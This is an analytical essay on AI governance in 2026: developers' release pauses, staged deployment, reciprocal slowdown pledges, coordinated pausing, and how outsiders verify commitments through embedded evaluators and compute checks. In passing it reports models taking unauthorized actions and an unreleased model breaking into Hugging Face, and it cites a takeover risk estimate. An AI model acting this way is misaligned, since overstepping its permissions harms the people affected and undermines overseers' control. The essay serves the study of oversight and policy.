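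Johnson's article treats the release pause and the six-week delay as a single decision. The headline of Nolan's article also describes a paused release, though the text is mainly about training. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the six weeks apply to pre-training, so the delayed model, which Anthropic has not begun to train, cannot be the one it is keeping from customers. The release pause has no end date.

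The pause covers only the general release of new frontier models. Existing models stay on sale, and a small, cheap new model would presumably be exempt. Anthropic can still give approved organisations a new version of Mythos. The pause doesn't cover the company's own use, although Anthropic separately limited that for one model.

Amodei did not say when the pause began, but Eadicicco described it on 30 November as still in force. Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general release three weeks earlier, on 9 November, so the pause either started after that or had delayed earlier launches, perhaps including Fable 5.2.

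The end condition makes sense because a more capable model needs a better filter. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of dangerous requests, times the share that the filter misses, times the damage each success does. If a new model's help makes each success four times as damaging, the filter has to miss a quarter as many requests to keep the risk the same. But Anthropic has published no target for the share missed, and it alone decides when the classifiers have improved enough, so it could end the pause at any time without contradicting anything it has said.

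Anthropic's written policy did not require this pause, so the company showed more restraint than it was obliged to. Investors did not react badly. Shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News, though the essay covered much more than the pause.

| Case in 2026 | Who went without | Condition for ending it | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Everyone but selected organisations | None for this model | Anthropic | General release of Fable 5 in June |
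| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Foreign nationals under the order, all customers in practice | None in the order, as Anthropic described it | US Commerce Department | Fable 5 back on 1 July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's customers | An unpublished safety bar | OpenAI | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | The general public | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | No end date |

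### Held models at work inside the company

None of the voluntary holds required the developer to stop using the model. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July. A hold also leaves the weights on the company's computers, where a thief could reach them.

Holding back a finished model may increase its use inside the company. A company that sells a model earns money from it and needs many of its chips to serve customers. If the company holds the model back, its only return on the cost of training comes from its staff using the model, and those chips are free for research. A long hold could therefore speed up development of the next model, unless there is a waiting period or some other limit on internal use.

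While a developer holds back a finished model, the public falls further behind if the developer keeps improving its internal models, as both companies have mostly done. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in the 47 days between METR's observation of an early Mythos 5.2 and the model's release, or about 1.8 at double the pace.

Some staff expect the gap to become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Anonymous sources may not represent their colleagues, and people alarmed by a model have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, the withholding of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's pause fit their account.

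A wide gap between a company's internal models and its released ones harms more than its customers. Legislators judge AI largely by the products they can try, and independent safety researchers study the models they can get. If both see only last year's abilities, they will write rules and design safeguards for outdated systems. The company also gains a private advantage in research, security and perhaps politics that nobody outside can measure.

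A developer can tell the public more about a model while still holding it back. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos Preview's abilities and behaviour while keeping the model from the public. OpenAI did not confirm that GPT-6.1 existed until a newspaper had found out. A promise to hold back a model should include a duty to disclose within a few weeks that the model exists and why the company is holding it back.

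### What outside users find

Even a cautious developer has good reason to avoid long holds, because internal testers miss things. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a company that tests it in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing the problem even once. If 5,000 outside users then have 20 conversations a day each, they will encounter it about once a day on average, and almost certainly within a week. On general release, with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times on the first day.

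The first group finds nearly every problem that the public would find at that frequency, but with about seven harmful conversations rather than thousands. This is the strongest reason to prefer staged release to either extreme. GPT-2's partners helped in a similar way by measuring the larger versions before publication.

The first group to get access may be a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Approved organisations want the model to work and have little reason to attack its safeguards, while some members of the public will spend months trying. Anthropic had already run a restricted programme with Mythos Preview, yet the government acted on a possible bypass of Fable 5 within three days of that model's public launch. A developer should therefore pay skilled attackers to join the first stage, and should not treat a month without incidents at hospitals and banks as evidence that criminals won't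 misuse the model.

Giving outsiders access for testing also has risks, because testers often need a model without its usual protections to learn what it can do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents involved models deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment allowed internet access. The first people outside a company to use a model may be using its most dangerous form, so the company has good reason to check how they will contain it before they begin.

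Learning from use is also safe only when early failures do limited harm. A developer can fix a model that gives bad legal advice after a few users complain. If a single successful misuse would give someone a biological weapon, releasing the model to even a small group of users is too dangerous, so the developer has to hold it back and test it on harmless substitutes. Cyberattacks fall somewhere between these cases in severity, which may be why so many of the 2026 arrangements concern them.

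### Releases that cannot be undone

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every copy ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its partners. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-2, because each stage of the 2019 release put another set of weights on the internet. If OpenAI had discovered in September that the August version was dangerous, it could only have cancelled the November release.

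A bad release can do far more damage if the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose it does $10 million of damage a day. If the developer needs 20 days to notice the problem and withdraw the model, the damage comes to $200 million. If the weights are public and the world needs two years to build defences, it comes to $7.3 billion. Publishing weights has benefits, since independent researchers can then study a model that no company can take away from them. But because nobody can reverse it, publishing weights needs a much stricter check than a release the company can undo.

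A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can do so in stages. It can first offer the model as a service it can shut off. It can then let selected outsiders retrain copies in a secure environment, since anyone could retrain the model once the weights were public. Safeguards that run on the developer's computers, such as misuse classifiers, will not protect downloaded copies, so a good record as a service is not enough to justify publishing the weights. The developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe with all of its protections removed.

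## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may make nobody safer. Reciprocal commitments can avoid this problem because no developer has to slow down unless the others do. Whether they work depends largely on what a developer would do once it was sure its rivals had slowed.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below stand for everything A cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding a disaster. B's payoffs mirror A's.

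| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Slow | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, A gets one point more by racing than by slowing, whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. A bare promise by A to slow if B slows does not help here, because A gains by breaking it once B slows.

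Only a penalty for racing of more than 1 changes this. With a penalty of 1.5, A would get 2.5 by racing against a slow B and −0.5 by racing against a fast one, so it would slow in both cases. But under a reciprocal promise, a developer is normally free to race if its rival does, so the penalty would apply only if A raced while B slowed. A would then slow only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to slow. In general, that probability has to exceed 1 divided by the penalty, so with a penalty of 4 it would only have to exceed 25%.

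The *stag hunt* is named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. In this version, developer A gets 4 if both developers slow, 3 if only B slows, 1 if both race, and 0 if only A slows. A therefore prefers to slow if B slows and to race if B races. If *p* is the probability that B slows, A expects 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. The two are equal at *p* = 50%, and above that A expects more from slowing. A reciprocal promise can therefore help even without a penalty for breaking it, by convincing each developer that the other will probably slow.

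Even in a stag hunt, a developer's promise to slow down is weak evidence that it will. A developer that intends to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival slows and only 1 if its rival races, so it also has a reason to promise restraint.

Whether an AI developer is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what it believes. A company that expects to handle the risks well and make a fortune by winning is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks an unrestrained race could end in the loss of human control is probably in a stag hunt. If a company of each kind competes, the first will race unless it faces a penalty, and the second will race too once it realises that the first will.

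Developers also make this choice repeatedly. If A races in one round of a prisoner's dilemma and B responds by racing from then on, A gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later one. The loss of future cooperation can serve as the penalty, provided B can tell that A has cheated. That loss would not deter a developer that expected one burst of progress to put it permanently ahead, which is a real possibility if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

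### Who goes first

The simplest reciprocal promise is "we will if they will". Two developers can make it sincerely and still keep racing for years, each waiting for the other to act first.

One developer can break a deadlock with its rivals by taking a small step alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period. Amodei describes how such steps spread through competition for staff. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival is less likely to give up six weeks of training to win over a few job candidates.

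Another solution is a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed. Here is an invented one:

> Once OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least two other developers on the attached list have signed this text, we will wait 60 days before using any new frontier model in capability research. Any signer may withdraw if the auditor finds that another has broken the rule.

Signing early is safe because nobody has to slow down until the others have joined. The Paris climate agreement similarly took effect only after at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55% of emissions had joined. The emissions requirement prevented a large group of small emitters from bringing it into force alone. An AI pledge would need to name the most important companies for the same reason.

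Choosing how many developers must sign before a pledge takes effect is difficult. If six developers each have an independent 80% chance of being willing to sign, there is a 26% chance that all six will be willing and a 90% chance that at least four will. But a pledge that takes effect with four signers leaves up to two rivals free to race, and in a prisoner's dilemma every developer would like to be one of those two. A pledge could address this by requiring mild restraint once four had signed and stricter restraint once all six had.

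### Coordinated pausing

The most developed scheme of this kind predates the events of 2026. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a dangerous discovery at one company should stop work at the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
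3. The other developers are told, and they also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test that started the pause.

The pause would cover training, fine-tuning and deployment. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research.

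Coordinated pausing makes a reciprocal promise much easier to act on, because a test result triggers it and developers don't have to guess what a rival intends. Its weak point is the word "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave for later research to define. A rival could claim that its model differs in size, training data or safeguards. Anthropic made this kind of claim about its guardrails during OpenAI's August halt. It may have been right, but under coordinated pausing someone outside the company should have checked the claim.

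Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with penalties. They could all hire the same auditor, which would test every company's models, order pauses and decide when work could resume. Or the law could require them to pause. Alaga and Schuett want a legal requirement eventually, but think the shared auditor is close to the best balance between what is good for society and what is feasible.

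A company can break a contract and pay the damages, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also mention that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause. That would be harder to treat as a business expense, though a developer with its own data centres could ignore it.

Developers might also misuse the scheme. A company that had fallen behind could try to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader could hold back its rivals by faking a failure. A shared auditor reduces both dangers because no developer controls the tests. Coordination would also ease pressure from investors. They can punish a company for pausing alone by moving their money to a rival, but they have fewer places to move it if all the leading companies pause.

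### The antitrust objection

Rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence.

Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by each promising to pause without discussing it with one another. They could also let an auditor pass on news of a failed test, and avoid exchanging commercial secrets, setting prices or output, or retaliating against companies that stay out. Governments could grant an exemption, as they have for matters of public importance in other industries.

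Most of these precautions weaken a reciprocal promise. Companies that cannot talk to each other will struggle to agree on a common threshold, and a ban on retaliation removes one of the penalties needed to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Using an auditor weakens the promise least, because each developer can sign its own contract to pause if anyone's model fails. An exemption would be better still, particularly if the government also enforced the agreement.

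Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. That is a fair reason for not having signed a joint pause, but a company can still slow down alone or ask for a law that would slow everyone.

### What people offered in 2026

In the second half of 2026, company leaders, employees and governments issued statements about slowing or controlling AI. None is known to require one developer to slow down automatically when another does.

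| Statement | Who made it | What they promised | Closest thing to a limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | More than 1,300 staff of frontier companies | Nothing | A request for tools to pace AI development |
| Altman's remarks, September | OpenAI's chief executive, to his staff | Nothing firm | A possible joint pause or slowdown |
| Three-step plan, September | Anthropic's chief executive | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | A call for joint limits on the rate of progress |
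| White House Accord, September | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None in the reported terms |
| Paris Call, November | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Disclosure, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms | The ability to stop a model, including during training |

In their letter, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, and the think tank IFP puts the total at over 1,300. According to IFP, the signers claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The signers did not promise to do anything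 themselves, such as refusing to work on a model, and they could not bind their employers. But companies depend on these employees, so the letter made it harder for executives to dismiss the idea as something only outsiders want.

In the second week of September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman acknowledged competitors could refuse. Altman had already discussed pacing with White House officials that summer. In his reported remarks, he did not specify which companies would have to join, what they would pause or for how long.

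Amodei published his plan on 12 September. Its first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would verify whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to taking this step unilaterally and immediately, and by late November it had begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps are for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not say what Anthropic would do if a particular rival accepted. Within two days, leaders of some other large AI companies had backed his call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

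The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Donald Trump and six companies signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers and describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits. Amodei considers the Accord a call for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

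The Accord is voluntary. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported the phrase "morally binding", which leaves any penalty for breaking it to public opinion. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is harsh, since the Accord includes outside audits, but it is right about speed. The Accord could matter more later, since Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

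The Paris Call came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), applies this last promise to training and internal use as well as to products, which makes it broader than many promises about release. But the signers promised only to be able to shut models down, and the text names no event that would require them to do so.

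The signers of the Paris Call include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. The list has changed since the meeting. An early version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six governments and ten companies and invited further endorsements. The later Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

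Google's absence weakens the Paris Call as a basis for reciprocity, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to worry about a leading rival. Google did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in endorsing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies seem much more willing to agree on principles than on a date to stop something.

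### Sincere offers and empty ones

A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did may be taking a real step towards an agreement. In a stag hunt, the main obstacle is doubt that the others will cooperate, and Altman's worry that competitors would refuse is this kind of doubt. Within a week of each other, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of slowing down, which should have reduced it. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is how a company in a stag hunt would see it.

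A company can also offer to slow down if its rivals do in order to sound careful, without expecting to have to slow down. Suppose it will slow only if all five of its rivals agree, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is about 17%, so the company can take credit for an offer it will probably never have to honour, and then blame any rival that refused.

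The best way to judge whether a company means its conditional offer is to see how it responds to a proposed law that would bind everyone. Such a law would meet the company's condition, so if the company opposes it, it has to explain why. There can be good reasons, such as a badly written bill, but a company that objects to every version probably did not mean its offer. Amodei's essay asks for legislation with speed limits, which supports the view that his offer is sincere, but the company's conduct in negotiations over an actual bill will be better evidence.

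A company that wants an agreement has a reason to say in its offer which rivals must join, what work it would stop and who would confirm that everyone had stopped. It would also prepare, for example by seeking advice from antitrust authorities or giving evaluators access before any deal exists. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are useful evidence of such preparation, because a joint limit would need people in that position.

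What a company does while it waits for its rivals is also evidence of whether its offer is sincere. By early December, no joint pause by OpenAI and Anthropic had become public, though each had slowed parts of its own work. A company that was only using its rivals as an excuse would have been less likely to slow down alone, although OpenAI also used its halts to repair its systems. Anthropic's offer is more credible than OpenAI's because Anthropic has already carried out part of its plan and asked for the rest to become law. But neither company has made a promise that a rival could accept immediately and then hold it to.

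Anthropic's written policy includes a duty to match careful competitors, which is closer to a reciprocal promise. But one careless competitor is enough to cancel that duty, and most reciprocal promises have the same weakness.

### Developers in China

Every company agreement described above leaves out China's developers. If they continue at full speed, American companies that pause could lose their lead without preventing anyone from building a dangerous model. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial advantage in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient.

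In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that China would catch up during a pause was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for that, US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to avoid building frontier language models for fear of their own government. The last expectation now looks wrong, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have built strong language models. The argument about short pauses still holds for halts of a few weeks, but not for slowing down over a year or two.

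A country with a lead can slow down for a while without any agreement. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and cut their pace by half. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after 16 months. The AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If that cut China's pace by a quarter, catching up would take 32 months.

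The group's proposal for regulating risk would also adjust gradually to China's behavior. The US government would first set a limit on risk that it could justify even if China did nothing, then tighten it if China adopted similar rules or relax it if China accelerated. In the group's illustration, an unrestrained race carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation by the United States alone reduces this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Those figures are guesses, but the design avoids the all-or-nothing condition that makes many reciprocal offers useless. However, relaxing the limit in response to China would allow more risk when the total was already rising.

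An agreement with China would be better, and some groundwork exists. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He wants to pursue coordination while keeping export controls, and these aims may conflict. The controls help preserve the lead that lets the United States slow down without falling behind, but if the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back, it has less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

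### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models cause a different problem for the scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, which requires developers to restrict access to models similar to one that has failed a test. Developers cannot restrict access to copies that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. That rule would not bind a company outside the scheme.

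The Paris Call doesn't commit its signers to withholding any weights, perhaps because several of them publish open weights. Its shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes every downloaded copy. Signers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing requests, and the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open development.

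A single published model could also cause a reciprocal promise to collapse. If developers agree to hold back a certain ability until everyone has safeguards, and an outsider then publishes a model that has it, the signers may decide that their restraint no longer protects anyone. They would often be right about that ability, but that would not justify resuming work on more capable models, because bringing the published model to the frontier would still take a great deal of computing power and skill. A well-written pledge would therefore release its signers only from the limit that the published model had made pointless.

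## What outsiders can check

A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have slowed. Regulators, customers and employees who might punish a broken promise need to know whether it was broken. Anyone can check some commitments in a minute, while for others the only evidence is on the developer's own computers. The table ranks five types of commitment by how easy a breach is to see, starting with the easiest.

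| What the promise covers | Evidence of a breach | Who could hold it | How outsiders could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The model is on sale | Anyone | The developer sells the held model under a new name or as a minor update |
| Stated access terms | Customer lists, usage records, users' own accounts | The developer, its cloud partners and approved customers | An approved customer shares its access, or the developer loosens its vetting |
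| Large training runs | Chip purchases, electricity use, job records | The developer, chip makers, cloud and power companies | The developer splits up the run, rents chips elsewhere or mislabels the work |
| Threshold findings | Test results, internal estimates, staff surveys | The developer and any evaluator it admits | The developer tests weakly, summarises favourably or puts off its conclusion |
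| Internal use | Logs of who used the model, and for what | The developer and embedded evaluators | Staff record capability research as safety work, or the logs leave out some uses |

A deployment hold belongs in the first row and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period in the last, so the commitments that restrain AI research most directly are the hardest to check. Even a deployment hold can be hard to check. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and later sold GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers can't measure how much the two differ.

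### Published documents

Most of what the public knows about these companies' conduct comes from documents the companies write themselves, mainly safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. These are good evidence of what a company promised, but weaker evidence that it kept its promises, since the company chooses what to include.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared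 since the model's release.

The survey results were not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which Anthropic only summarised. A reader with just the summary could not have found the miscounted answer.

Anthropic's next report, in August, had a different fault. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall gain might plausibly exceed two. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording made the threshold seem further off than it was. It was still arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2,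 so a regulator that punished only false statements would have had no grounds to act.

Published reports also arrive late. The August report described the situation on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A 14-day wait could begin and end within it. The August report did reveal an unreleased internal model, called Model 2, that outsiders could not have discovered for themselves. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A published document can therefore reveal internal use, but only when the developer decides to include it.

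### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see what a company does not report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

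Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Solaiman led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release in 2019. She is right, because six people can read only a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer produces in a week.

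METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from the companies it evaluates. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. The companies do give it free use of their models, which makes it slightly dependent on them, though a donor-funded group could give up that access.

Accenture would be a poor choice as the only judge of whether Anthropic should stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so Anthropic's share alone would be about 14 times METR's $71 million. Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.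 Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

Control over publication matters at least as much as money. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can still require redactions. Without a veto, a company can't keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public, though its redactions may remove the reasons for believing it.

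Anthropic had more power under the earlier terms for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For an earlier report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

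Anthropic cut nothing from the assessment by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it had a veto, but cut a great deal from METR's next assessment, when it no longer had one. The most likely explanation is that the later assessment drew on confidential data about how the company trains its models, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

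On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of a frontier developer's research. In it, METR examined whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and they held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists the data Anthropic offered, including measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing used for each, internal models' test scores and forecasts for a future model.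 METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced its employee-like access only two weeks before the work ended, so later studies will be a better test of that arrangement.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

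Adding other developers' models brought the ratio down to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

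METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and for a smaller share of the speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. All this applies best to tasks that a program or a model can grade, and may not hold for messier work.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

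The published numbers alone support the conclusion that progress sped up, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves the size of the speedup very uncertain. To be more confident in a doubling, readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. They have some reason to, since Anthropic didn't pay for the study, METR criticised the company's public report, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the rest.

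The assessment also showed why access matters. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could believe progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores made that hard to believe.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that it had met its threshold for the pace of research. The timing doesn't prove that METR made the company disclose sooner, but a threshold finding is harder to delay when outsiders have seen the same figures.

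### Judging safety and checking conduct

Cotra, one of METR's own researchers, doubts that verification should come first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her personal views, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence about the danger and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in going faster could join the debate, and readers could judge whether an evaluator was competent or merely friendly to the company.

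Her objection is strong against a claim such as "the risk is very low", because nobody agrees on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. It is much weaker against a promise about conduct. An evaluator can check whether Anthropic used a new model in capability research during the model's first 14 days mostly by reading access logs and job descriptions, which doesn't require a settled science of alignment. Embedded evaluators are therefore better able today to confirm that a developer kept its promises than to confirm that its models are safe.

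### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the looser White House Accord.

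Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access, to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Both assignments are worthwhile, but neither is to check whether OpenAI keeps a promise to pause. An evaluator with that job could have told the public on 1 October that training had restarted, 22 days before OpenAI did.

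Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Every evaluator should insist on this right, because without it readers can't tell whether an evaluator that reports no problems searched widely or narrowly.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could use, but much less sense for a broken promise, where it mainly protects the company. Someone also has to check afterward whether the fixes worked. BNN Bloomberg reported that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes after their pilot review of its monitoring.

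### Checking computing power from outside

Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, so inspectors can look for these even if the developer doesn't cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of how countries could check on each other, covers methods that would mostly work on companies too.

The simplest check is to count chips. A few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced ones, so their sales records show roughly who bought how many, and inspectors can compare those records with what they find in data centres. The count limits how much computing power a developer could hide. If a company owns 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 97% of them, the missing 3,000 could complete a run of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That run would break a cap of 10²⁵ operations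 but not one of 10²⁶.

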